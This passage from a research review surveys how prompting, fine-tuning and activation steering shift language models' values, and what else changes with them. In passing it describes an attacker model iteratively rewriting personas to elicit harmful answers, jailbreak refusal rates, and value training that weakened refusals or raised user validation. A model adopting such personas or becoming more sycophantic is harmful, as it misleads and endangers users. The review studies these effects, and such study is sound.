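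Input-dependence can explain at most some side effects, and it would be a poor explanation even of those if gated methods were as broad as constant steering at the same target change. A gate determines which inputs an intervention affects, but not what else changes in the answers to those inputs. If the model represents Achievement and Power along overlapping directions, lowering one will tend to lower the other in any answer about marks, however selective the gate is. The formulas therefore predict that the methods will differ greatly on chemistry questions but less in how far a change in Achievement spreads to neighbouring values on the Schwartz circle.

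## Side effects of prompting

A prompt often shifts a model's values by assigning it a persona, which is a character or role such as a person who prizes success or a strict headteacher. Personas also change how well models follow formatting rules, recall facts and solve problems, even when the question is unrelated to the role. Some of these changes are large.

### Roles and task performance

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks from real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role. One version kept the role, such as a cardiologist writing a hospital guideline, and the other left it out. Both contained the same rules that a program could check, such as a word limit, a forbidden keyword or a fixed closing phrase. The role reduced compliance with these rules in all eight models, by 17 points (Claude Sonnet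 4.6) to 30 points (Llama 3.3 70B).

The roles also had the effect users want, as a judge model rated expert depth higher in seven of the eight models, by up to 20 points. Ji and colleagues list invented detail, such as made-up references, as a second drawback, but its score changed by less than 2.5 points in every model and improved slightly in two. The evidence for the loss in rule-following is much stronger. Still, each conversation ran for three to five turns with a simulated user who reacted to earlier answers, so the later turns of paired conversations differ in more than the role.

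Prompting can also impair factual recall. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks, scored out of ten by a judge model, expert personas raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 and lowered the score for coding by the same amount. In one example, Mistral 7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice when it had no persona. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3 instead of one.

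Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that weakens its recall. The models most heavily trained to obey system prompts lost the most accuracy on MMLU, which supports this explanation. They also gained the most in safety. A long "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) from 53.2% to 70.9%. This figure covers only attacks, so it doesn't measure whether the persona also made the model refuse harmless requests.

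*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference. However, adding irrelevant details to a persona lowered performance by almost 30 points in some cases.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, report even larger shifts, but they didn't use prompts. They gave models high or low levels of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) by amplifying or suppressing individual neurons. This is closer to activation steering. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus a range of sizes of Qwen2.5, on six benchmarks:

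- IFEval, which checks compliance with explicit instructions
- MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which test expert knowledge
- BBH and MuSR, which test multi-step reasoning
- GSM8K, which tests arithmetic

Averaged over the four models, all ten trait settings raised IFEval accuracy, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, and lowered BBH accuracy. Low extraversion lowered BBH accuracy most, by 39.5 points. The direction of the change was the same in every model on BBH and in nearly every case on IFEval, but it varied more between models on GPQA and MuSR. In the largest Qwen2.5 model (14 billion parameters), the effects on reasoning and arithmetic shrank until they were almost indistinguishable from noise.

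High and low levels of the same trait both damaged BBH performance, so at least part of the damage probably comes from disturbing the neurons rather than from the personality. The IFEval result is also in the opposite direction from what Ji and colleagues found using the same checking method. The personas and models differed as well, but the reversal is a good reason not to treat Chen and colleagues' figures as side effects of prompting.

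### What comes along with a prompted value

Prompting a model to hold a value also changes behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) gave seven models prompts such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", followed by a one-sentence definition of the value. It then measured the models' politics, personality, everyday behaviour and willingness to give to charity. Prompts for conservation or self-enhancement values produced more agreement with conservative political statements than prompts for the other two groups of values.

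These links resemble the ones psychologists find in people. The correlation between the models' pattern and the human one averaged 0.78 for a charity game and 0.39 for a scale of helpfulness. The resemblance is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a population, but for a company that only wants its study assistant to put less weight on achievement, a political shift would be a side effect. A tendency across a population also becomes a stereotype when a model applies it to everyone who holds the value, since many people who care about tradition aren't politically conservative.

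Prompting a model to express a value may make its vocabulary more stereotypical. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the words associated with a value when a model is prompted to express it and when it does so unprompted. For Tradition, the prompted list includes "honor", "heritage" and "identity", while the unprompted list has more ordinary words such as "local", "experience" and "choose". But word lists can't show whether the model's advice also changed.

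Prompting a model to adopt a persona with particular values can also make its answers more harmful. In *When Personas Become Harmful*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026) paired controversial topics with personas based on Schwartz values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the personas raised average harmfulness from 0.05 to 0.57 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.03 to 0.62 in Qwen3 14B. Personas built on Power and Tradition produced harmful answers most reliably.

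Shen and colleagues searched for personas that cause harm, so these numbers aren't base rates. The first drafts resembled questionnaire items, such as a man to whom religious belief is important, and usually didn't produce a harmful answer. An attacker model then rewrote the topics and personas over several rounds, and about half the cases ended in a harmful answer. One finished persona commands a paramilitary group and regards compromise as betrayal. That description goes far beyond stating a value, so the results show what a determined user can get a model to say rather than how a sentence about achievement would affect a study assistant.

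### Instructions and examples

All of these prompts state the role or value outright. A prompt can instead give examples and let the model infer the value, but there is little evidence on how the side effects compare. In the closest test, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the instruction with a values questionnaire completed by a model that had received the instruction. The scores below measure how closely the links between values and behaviour matched those in people, where 100 would be a perfect correlation.

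| Model | Instruction | Completed questionnaire | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.6 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.9 | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.9 | 18.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.4 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| Average of all seven models | 59.0 | 41.5 | 55.6 |

Some models inferred the value about as well as they followed the instruction, while others largely failed. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the largest model did worst. That model also did worse with the instruction and questionnaire together than with the instruction alone.

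However, a low score could mean either that the model did not adopt the value, or that it adopted it without the human-like spillover into politics and giving, which would be an advantage for the study assistant. The examples also came from a completed questionnaire, whereas a company would be more likely to use sample conversations. The experiment therefore shows that examples are less dependable than instructions, but not whether their side effects are larger or smaller for the same change in the target.

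### Two values or nineteen

The amount of information in a prompt also matters. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to make a model's advice reflect individual users' values. They took 152 very different value profiles from a survey of 959 Americans, covering the 19 values in Schwartz's refined list. They also generated 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict, such as a choice between an artistic residency and caring for neighbours. They used most of the scenarios to create training data for steering vectors and LoRA adapters, and kept 132 for the final test. Testing all 152 profiles on these 132 scenarios gave 20,064 answers for each personalised condition.

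One prompt described the user's priorities on all 19 values. Another named only the two that mattered most for the question. To choose them, a classifier gave each value $v$ a relevance $r_v$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh multiplied by $u_v$, the user's rating of that value relative to their own average:

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

Suppose a user rates Achievement 1.2 above their average and Personal security 0.8 above it. If a question is centrally about achievement and only partly about security, achievement scores 1.2 and security scores 0.4. The prompt includes the two highest-scoring values. It also lists up to two relevant values that the user considers less important, with an instruction to give them lower priority.

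The main test used Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and the rank correlation $\rho$ measures how closely the resulting order of the values matched the user's own. A second judge rated from 1 to 5 how well the reasoning supported the advice. The last column divides the fall in that rating by the gain in $\rho$, both relative to the unmodified model.

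| Condition | Match with user's values ($\rho$) | Logical quality | Logic lost per 0.1 gained in $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.131 | 3.995 | – |
| Prompt with demographics | 0.133 | 3.953 | – |
| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.292 | 3.637 | 0.22 |
| Prompt with two values | 0.372 | 3.811 | 0.08 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.460 | 0.26 |
| LoRA-DPO | 0.377 | 3.699 | 0.12 |
| Steering and two-value prompt | 0.478 | 3.163 | 0.24 |
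| LoRA-DPO and two-value prompt | 0.522 | 3.410 | 0.15 |

The shorter list gave a better match and better reasoning than the full list. Telling the model the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity barely improved the match.

The shorter list may not explain the whole advantage, though. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed the clause about low-priority values in a smaller run, $\rho$ fell from 0.363 to 0.295, almost the same as with the 19-value prompt, while logical quality rose slightly, from 3.807 to 3.875. Comparing separate runs is rough, but it suggests that much of the advantage comes from telling the model which of the competing values to play down. The full profile also included the user's low priorities, but it didn't identify which ones were relevant to the question.

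The two-value prompt was also precise, at least on average. On a scale from 1 to 6, human readers rated the target values 0.19 points higher than in the unmodified model's answers. Their ratings rose by 0.01 for other relevant values and by less than 0.005 for irrelevant ones. However, increases and decreases can cancel out in these averages, and the intended effect was also small.

### Which values resist prompts

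Some values are harder to shift by prompt than others. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used World Values Survey items to score models on Schwartz's ten values. They compared how far prompts, step-by-step reasoning, SFT and DPO could shift each value in two small models. The table gives the absolute shifts for prompts and SFT.

| Value | Llama 3.2 3B, prompt | Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | Qwen2.5 7B, prompt | Qwen2.5 7B, SFT |
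|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Achievement | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Hedonism | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Stimulation | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Self-direction | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Universalism | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Benevolence | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Tradition | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Conformity | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
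| Security | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Zhang and colleagues counted a shift as effective if it was comparable to the differences between national populations. They concluded that a prompt is enough for 12 of the 20 combinations of model and value. These include Achievement in both models, so a prompt could be enough for the study assistant. They describe Power and Tradition as deeply rooted.

The evidence that Power needs fine-tuning is weak. The paper describes a prompt that raised Power in Qwen2.5 from 0.44 to 0.85. On a second dataset, prompts produced an effective shift in four of the five cases that supposedly needed fine-tuning, including Power in both models. Tradition resisted prompts in both models on both datasets, and so did Security in the Llama model. In Qwen2.5, even SFT and DPO failed to move Tradition far enough, so its resistance isn't specific to prompting.

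Resistance also depends on whether researchers measure the final score or the gain. In the advice experiment of Poole and Jahanbakhsh, the two-value prompt raised $\rho$ from 0.19 to 0.47 for users who put Tradition first, one of the best results for any group. For users who put Dominance first, $\rho$ rose by about as much, 0.27, but only reached 0.23 because it started at −0.04. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call self-enhancement values, such as Dominance, the hardest to steer, but this group's low final score mainly reflects the model's starting point.

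### Is prompting the mildest method?

In the advice experiment, the two-value prompt, LoRA-DPO and steering were roughly equal in strength, each producing a $\rho$ between 0.34 and 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt lowered logical quality the least, by 0.18 points, compared with 0.30 for LoRA-DPO and 0.54 for steering.

The 19-value prompt, however, reduced logical quality nearly as much per unit of gain as steering did. In a second test on Qwen3 8B, it lowered the logic score from 4.07 to 2.90, further than steering alone did, although Poole and Jahanbakhsh hadn't tuned the steering as carefully for that model. On Qwen3, LoRA-DPO reduced logical quality the least per unit of gain, by 0.06 points per 0.1 of $\rho$ compared with 0.13 for the two-value prompt, but it moved the target only about a third as far, so the two weren't matched in strength.

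The judge may also overstate how much changing the weights lowers quality. It rated answers from LoRA-DPO with the two-value prompt 0.56 points below those of the unmodified model, while human readers put the gap at 0.22. The readers agreed only weakly with one another, so their figure is uncertain too. A drop in logical quality is also only one kind of side effect. Measuring it wouldn't capture the loss of 17 to 30 points in rule-following that Ji and colleagues found with role prompts.

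A prompt's side effects can also look small because the prompt had little effect on its target. In the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues tested, SFT shifted Power five times as far as the prompt did, so less spillover from the prompt wouldn't by itself show that prompting is more selective.

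## Side effects of fine-tuning towards a value

Fine-tuning a model towards an ordinary value, such as empathy or honesty, can also change what it refuses and how human it sounds. Yet it can leave the model's other values almost unchanged, at least as measured by a questionnaire. The side effects seem to depend largely on whether the training data include examples of what should stay the same.

### Training on answers that express a value

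In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models towards 15 values. Their list differs from Schwartz's because they treat a value as a trait that shows in a model's text, such as acknowledging a user's feelings. The list includes positive values such as empathy, honesty and legality, neutral ones such as privacy, creativity and engagement, and two negative ones, deception and violence. The other seven are fairness, justice, open-mindedness, curiosity, humour, personalisation and discretion.

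The training data came from four public collections of paired answers, which developers use to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. A language model listed the values each answer expressed. To train for honesty, for example, Arora and colleagues kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed honesty and used DPO to train a model to prefer that answer, even if the original raters had rejected it. The training sets for different values ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy. Human annotators checking samples found the intended value in 99% of the violence examples but only 38% of the empathy ones, possibly because people expect empathy from any chatbot and notice only unusual amounts.

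If the honest answers also tend to be longer, more cautious or more polite than the rejected ones, the model can learn those qualities from DPO too, because the data doesn't indicate which differences to ignore.

The eight models had 8 to 13 billion parameters. Three were base models, which have had no training as assistants, and five had been through SFT or full assistant training. Each model wrote 6,360 texts on political issues for each value. The table gives the percentage of texts that expressed the intended value, averaged over all 15 values.

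| Model | Unchanged | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| OLMo 2 base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| Mistral base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 SFT | 3.0 | 33.8 | 4.1 | 38.2 |
| OLMo 2 SFT | 2.8 | 25.5 | 4.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Instruct | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

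In the five assistant models, training alone raised the figure by less than 2 points, while a system prompt that named the value raised it by 13 to 51 points. The tests of safety and human-like language compared the unchanged model with one that had both the training and the prompt, so they can't show how much of the side effects came from the training.

Closely related values tended to appear alongside the intended one. Models trained and prompted for creativity often expressed innovation too, those for justice also expressed fairness, and those for honesty also expressed respect and transparency. Some of this overlap may come from labelling, because the model that listed the values could give one passage two names. Empathy, understanding and respect were also among the most common values in many of the models, including the assistant models trained towards violence, so they are probably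 defaults rather than effects of the target value. In the assistant models, neither deception nor violence was among the five most common values, even when it was the target.

The strength of DPO depends on β, a setting that controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. With the prompt in place, lowering β from 0.9 to 0.01 raised the share of texts expressing fairness from 39% to 82%, and the share expressing creativity from 10% to 51%. Arora and colleagues tested safety and human-like language only at β = 0.1, so their results don't show how either changes as the model expresses the trained value more often.

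### Refusals, human-like language and toxicity

Arora and colleagues measured human-like language with a benchmark that covers 14 behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions, a family or a body. On average across the models, fine-tuning towards any of the 15 values increased expressions of empathy and validation of the user. Empathy training also led to more claims of emotion and sentience, and humour training led Mistral Instruct to claim a physical form. Claims to have desires became less common, but they had been frequent in the unchanged models.

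Arora and colleagues interpret the extra validation as sycophancy, though the benchmark doesn't test whether a model agrees with false statements. They contrast their results with a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who trained models to be warmer and found more sycophancy and more factual errors. The value-trained models mostly avoided such errors. Their MMLU and GSM8K scores hardly changed, while the average change on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ranged from a fall of 5.6 in the Llama base model to a rise of 4.2 in Llama Instruct. The difference may be due to the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues used answers that GPT-4 had rewritten to sound warmer, whereas the value-trained models learned from preference data that was already used to improve instruction-following and question answering.

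The safety test consisted of 500 harmful instructions. Models fine-tuned towards privacy or towards positive values such as empathy, honesty and legality refused more of them than the unchanged models did. Fine-tuning towards deception or violence lowered refusals, and fine-tuning towards creativity lowered them even more. The paper's ethics section warns that positive or neutral values can reduce safety, but the refusal results support this only for creativity, a neutral value. The results also don't show whether the more cautious models refused harmless requests, because every instruction was harmful.

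The evidence of harm is stronger for training towards whole profiles of values. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on 154 profiles of Schwartz's ten values. They took 140 profiles from respondents to the European Social Survey and constructed 14 extreme ones, such as a person who cares only about power. They trained each model to write arguments that fitted its profile and then to rate statements accordingly. The comparison below includes models fine-tuned on data unrelated to values. The last column gives the share of continuations that were negative about a social group.

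| Version of Llama 2 7B | Toxicity probability | Negative about a group |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 17.02% | 7.59% |
| Value profile in the prompt | 17.71% | 16.31% |
| Fine-tuned to a value profile | 30.93% | 18.49% |
| Fine-tuned to summarise dialogues | 17.61% | 22.44% |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions (Alpaca) | 4.89% | 15.85% |

Toxicity rose only after value training, whereas negative statements about groups rose after every kind of fine-tuning and even with a prompt. Toxic training text probably didn't cause the rise in toxicity, because an automatic classifier gave only 5 of more than 8,000 samples a toxicity score above 50%. Fine-tuning reproduced the profiles more closely than prompting did (with an error of 0.076 against 0.108), so the two methods weren't matched in strength.

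The type of harm varied with the value. Across the 154 models, a higher weight on Hedonism was associated with more harmful answers about sexual content. Power was associated with more hate speech but fewer harmful answers about deception and privacy violations, and Achievement with less hate speech. Universalism, which most people would consider a good value, had one of the strongest links to harmful answers about deception and political campaigning. Choi and colleagues argue that such links often match findings about people, but the links are correlations across profiles that differ in many values at once.

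Fine-tuning towards values can also reduce toxicity. Shen and colleagues, whose harmful personas were discussed under the side effects of prompting, fine-tuned models on answers that followed global citizenship values. Harmfulness under those personas fell by 0.15 in Qwen3 8B and 0.37 in Qwen3 14B, on a scale from 0 to 1, but answers were less faithful to the persona. Toxicity also fell on RealToxicityPrompts, the benchmark used for the toxicity figures above, which involves no persona. The training answers showed the models how to respond safely, whereas the arguments used to teach the value profiles gave no guidance on harmful requests.

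Safety training also has side effects on values. According to *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), it made models less likely to attribute minds to animals and natural objects as well as to themselves, and it lowered their spiritual belief. After this training, the models attributed minds to non-human things less than people do.

### Holding the other values in place

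Nie and colleagues used SFT to train a separate LoRA adapter for each of Schwartz's ten values. They combined 594 short statements expressing these values with differently worded instructions to make 16,000 survey questions. The training answer was 1 for statements expressing the target value. For all other statements, it was the model's usual rating before training, so that those ratings would stay unchanged.

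In principle, the training is selective mainly because the data includes the unchanged ratings. Suppose a model usually rates achievement and benevolence statements 5 and power statements 3, and is trained to rate achievement statements 1. If the data contained only achievement statements, a model that answered 1 to everything would fit them perfectly. With the other statements included, answering 1 to everything is wrong on most of the data, so the optimiser has to find a change that depends on what the statement is about. In a LoRA adapter, that means a vector $a$ that responds to achievement and little else.

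The Schwartz circle predicts that when Achievement falls, Power falls with it and Benevolence rises. Training to hold the Power and Benevolence ratings fixed also works against this pattern, because it penalises both changes.

The target value fell by more than 2 points in all three models on statements that were not in the training data. The table shows the average absolute change across the other values.

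| Model | Fall in target value | Change in other values | Off-target ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 2.26 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.57 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Changes to Achievement were slightly more selective than average. Its rating fell by 2.60 to 3.30 points while the other values moved by 0.11 to 0.54, for ratios between 0.04 and 0.16. The least selective results include Security in Llama, where the rating fell by 3.07 and the other values changed by 0.89.

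Some of the off-target change is probably unrelated to the target value. In Falcon, training to lower Hedonism didn't lower it, yet the other ratings still moved by 0.24, not far below that model's average of 0.31. Sampling noise or the general effect of training on questionnaires could explain this shift. The published averages also don't show which values moved or in what direction, so we can't tell whether Power fell together with Achievement.

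General ability fell slightly. Averaged over the ten adapters, MMLU accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.3 points and GSM8K accuracy by 0.2 to 2.0 points, depending on the model.

### From ratings to moral judgements

A company that fine-tunes a model to change its advice needs the change to appear outside questionnaires too. Nie and colleagues tested this with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has just paid off their own debts refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. The more a person values security, the more likely they are to side with the poster. GPT-4o labelled each post with its central value and the verdicts that a high or low regard for that value would favour. Two human annotators rated samples of these labels for reasonableness, with average scores of 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5.

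The model assigned probabilities to three verdicts: in the wrong, not in the wrong, and neutral. The score, called probability gain, is

$$PG = \Delta p_{\text{low}} - \Delta p_{\text{high}} + 0.5\,\Delta p_{\text{other}}$$

where each $\Delta p$ is the change in a verdict's probability relative to a control model. The control went through the same survey training with none of its usual ratings altered, which separates the effect of lowering a value from that of practising questionnaires. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from the high-value verdict to the low-value one gives a gain of 10%, so the gains look larger than the underlying shifts in probability.

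| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.51% | 25.62% | 8.72% |
| Achievement | 13.66% | 19.21% | 39.58% |
| Power | −0.87% | 7.43% | 5.35% |
| Security | 10.64% | 12.35% | 60.66% |
| Conformity | −3.58% | −2.39% | −3.04% |
| Benevolence | 3.48% | 9.04% | 13.98% |
| Universalism | 3.62% | 8.17% | 14.55% |
| Weighted average | 5.08% | 10.58% | 18.50% |

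The ratings clearly influenced judgements, but the effect varied widely in size. Qwen's average depends heavily on Security and would be about 9.5% without it. Each adapter was tested only on posts about its own value, so the results don't show whether lowering Achievement also changed verdicts on posts about other values, such as loyalty or fairness.

Training in the opposite direction had less effect. When Nie and colleagues set the target's rating to 6 instead of 1, the average gains in the intended direction were 0.61%, 3.61% and 2.11%. Most ratings were already high, which left little room to raise them.

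Conformity is the clearest failure. Its survey rating fell by 1.9 to 3.1 points, but the judgements didn't change to match in any model. Nie and colleagues suspected the wording of the conformity statements. About three-quarters contained words of restraint, such as "follow", "rules" and "respect", and only a fifth contained words of action, such as "choose" or "support". They had GPT-4o rewrite the statements as things a person actively does, then repeated the training. The gains became positive in all three models, at 3.55%, 2.81% and 2.03%.

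Rewriting in the other direction weakened three values that had transferred well. The gain for Universalism in Qwen fell from 14.55% to −11.76%. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the value, but that may not always be possible. For example, Self-direction is about choosing for oneself, so a statement with less choice in it arguably expresses less of the value. Even so, the results suggest that the training changes how the model responds to particular kinds of wording as well as to the value itself.

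The last test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which a model chooses actions to score points and the benchmark counts harmful actions. Lowering Achievement reduced game scores by 3.1 to 9.6 and reduced harmful actions in all three models. The company would welcome fewer harmful actions from its study assistant but might not welcome lower scores, since it wants the assistant's advice to emphasize prizes less without making the assistant worse at assigned tasks.

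Training models to lower Power had mixed effects. The game score rose in Qwen and fell in the other two models, while the measure of power-seeking rose by 5.45 in Llama, the opposite of the intended effect. Nie and colleagues point out that their power statements mostly describe legitimate influence, wealth and reputation, whereas the games record the pursuit of power through a character's actions.

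### The comparison with DPO and steering

Nie and colleagues also tried DPO and activation steering with the same survey statements, each paired with a generated statement of the opposite attitude. They applied the steering vectors to either the attention heads' output or the residual stream. The table shows average probability gains on the Reddit posts.

| Method | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
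|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.08% | 10.58% | 18.50% |
| DPO | 1.13% | −3.59% | 0.29% |
| Steering, attention | 0.09% | 0.72% | 1.18% |
| Steering, residual stream | −0.75% | 0.96% | −0.41% |

On average, the alternatives barely changed the target value, but some of these averages combine large shifts in opposite directions. In Llama, residual-stream steering produced a gain of 7.28% for Self-direction and a loss of 15.75% for Achievement. In the Achievement case, the vector was meant to make the model value achievement less, but it moved the model's verdicts in the wrong direction.

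The three methods also used different data about the other values. SFT used the model's own ratings for them. DPO trained the model to prefer the statement that endorsed each non-target value over its opposite, which could strengthen those values rather than leave them unchanged. The steering vectors came only from pairs about the target. Nie and colleagues don't report how much DPO or steering changed the other values, so the experiment is evidence that SFT transferred better in this setting, but it doesn't show that SFT had fewer side effects at the same strength.

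### Why the two studies point in different directions

The survey adapters look selective partly because their training data specified the answers for other values, while the preference pairs that Arora and colleagues used didn't. Preference pairs also contain whole answers, so training on them can directly change tone, length and willingness to help. Survey examples only train the model to output a single digit, which has much less direct effect on style.

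Nie and colleagues measured spillover with the same kind of questionnaire they used for training, and didn't test refusals, toxicity or human-like language. An adapter could keep a model's benevolence rating at 5 and still make the model validate users more or refuse less, because the rating doesn't constrain either behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested those behaviours, but with a prompt that caused most of the target change in the assistant models, so their results can't give an off-target ratio for fine-tuning.

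Nie and colleagues also didn't train a version without the held ratings, so how much these ratings contributed can only be inferred. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, come closest to such a test. They trained Qwen3 4B with SFT or DPO on examples of one value at a time, and asked it to judge actions in social situations before and after training. For each situation, they recorded how far each of the ten values had moved, then calculated how strongly the movements of every pair of values were correlated.

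The correlations between values were weak. The summary score, nVAT, averaged between 0.10 and 0.14 for both kinds of fine-tuning, about the same as for prompts with a few examples. With ten values, and excluding each value's correlation with itself, an nVAT of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04 between two values. By itself, this suggests that values hardly change together even when nothing in the data keeps them fixed.

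In most cases, however, the target hardly moved either. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gain when lowering Power was −0.01 with SFT and 0.09 with DPO, and both methods moved Security in the wrong direction. Stimulation is the main exception, with a gain of 0.25 under SFT and an nVAT of 0.11. Even there, nVAT would miss a side effect that was the same in every situation, such as a uniform drop in Benevolence, because the drop wouldn't correlate with anything.

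## Side effects of activation steering

Steering a language model towards one behaviour usually changes many others. One experiment steered three models towards about fifty behaviours each, one at a time, and each steering vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. These changes follow patterns, and researchers can partly predict their direction without steering the model. When the target is a value, some of the changes resemble the pattern in the Schwartz circle, which places related values next to each other, so a shift in a neighbouring value may be partly inherent in the target value.

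### From the added vector to the output

Suppose an engineer adds a vector at layer 16 of a model with 34 layers. The vector stays in the residual stream, and every later layer reads the shifted stream and may compute something different as a result. Let $\Delta_k$ be the total change that has built up when the stream reaches layer $k$, and let $f_k$ be what that layer adds. Leaving aside the influence of other tokens, the change that leaves the layer is

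$$\Delta_{k+1} = \Delta_k + f_k(h_k + \Delta_k) - f_k(h_k) \approx (I + J_k)\,\Delta_k$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the change as it is, and the matrix $J_k$ describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Over several layers these matrices multiply together, so a small added vector reaches a later layer as roughly the original vector multiplied by a single matrix. That matrix differs from text to text, but an average across texts can work well. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), a matrix of this kind predicted the direction of the change at the later layer with a cosine similarity of 0.79 on held-out cases, where 1 is a perfect match.

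Steering can affect other behaviours at any stage. The vector itself may contain more than the target. If the texts that endorse achievement are also longer and more energetic than the texts that play it down, the average difference between them includes length and energy. Later layers may then respond to the shift in ways unrelated to achievement. Finally, a change in one behaviour can limit another within the answer, since a shorter answer has room for fewer examples whatever the vector contains.

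### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these effects systematically in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They listed 67 behaviours of a chat assistant, from asking clarifying questions to refusing risky requests, in seven groups that include coding, tutoring and safety.

For each behaviour, they built a vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, and added it at a middle layer on every token. They kept a vector only if it reliably moved its own behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52 vectors on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen. Behaviours without a working vector still counted as possible side effects.

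The test prompts came from six settings, with 16 prompts in each, because a side effect is visible only in situations where it can occur. A request to book a flight, for example, reveals little about refusals. For each vector, Ong and colleagues found the widest range of steering strengths, from negative to positive, at which the text stayed coherent. They generated four answers per prompt at each of five strengths in that range, or roughly 128,000 answers per model. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.

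They then fitted a straight line for each prompt and each pair of behaviours. If $s$ is the score of the measured behaviour at strength $\alpha$, and $\bar\alpha$ is the average strength, the slope is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\,s}{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2}$$

where the sums run over all 20 answers to the prompt. Suppose the strengths are −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04, and the average scores for initiative at those strengths are 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.9. The slope is 0.054 / 0.004 = 13.5 points per unit of strength. The range is 0.08 wide, so initiative rises by 13.5 × 0.08 = 1.08 points from one end to the other. Averaging the slopes over all 96 prompts gives one entry in a table that Ong and colleagues call the cross-effect matrix. Its rows are the steered behaviours and its columns are the measured ones.

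A pair of behaviours counts as coupled if its average slope is too far from zero to be chance, after correcting for the thousands of pairs tested. By this standard, 33% of pairs were coupled on Gemma 3 4B, 49% on Gemma 3 12B and 50% on Qwen. The typical coupled behaviour changed by 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full steering range. Steering from zero in only one direction covers half that range, so it should produce about half the change.

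Some effects were much larger. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers cut the use of examples by 0.92. A company that steered its study assistant to be brief could remove much of the teaching as well as the padding. On the same model, the vector for initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while the one for detecting harmful intent affected 9.

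Ong and colleagues also added random vectors to test whether any change to the activations would cause this much disturbance. These vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This suggests that the side effects come from the particular directions of the steering vectors, but the evidence is weak because the control covered only six entries of the matrix and one random seed.

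The judge is another source of uncertainty. A second judge from a different model family ranked the answers almost identically (a correlation of 0.93). But when one of the paper's authors rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge met the preset standard on only four. The pattern of couplings is therefore more reliable than their exact sizes.

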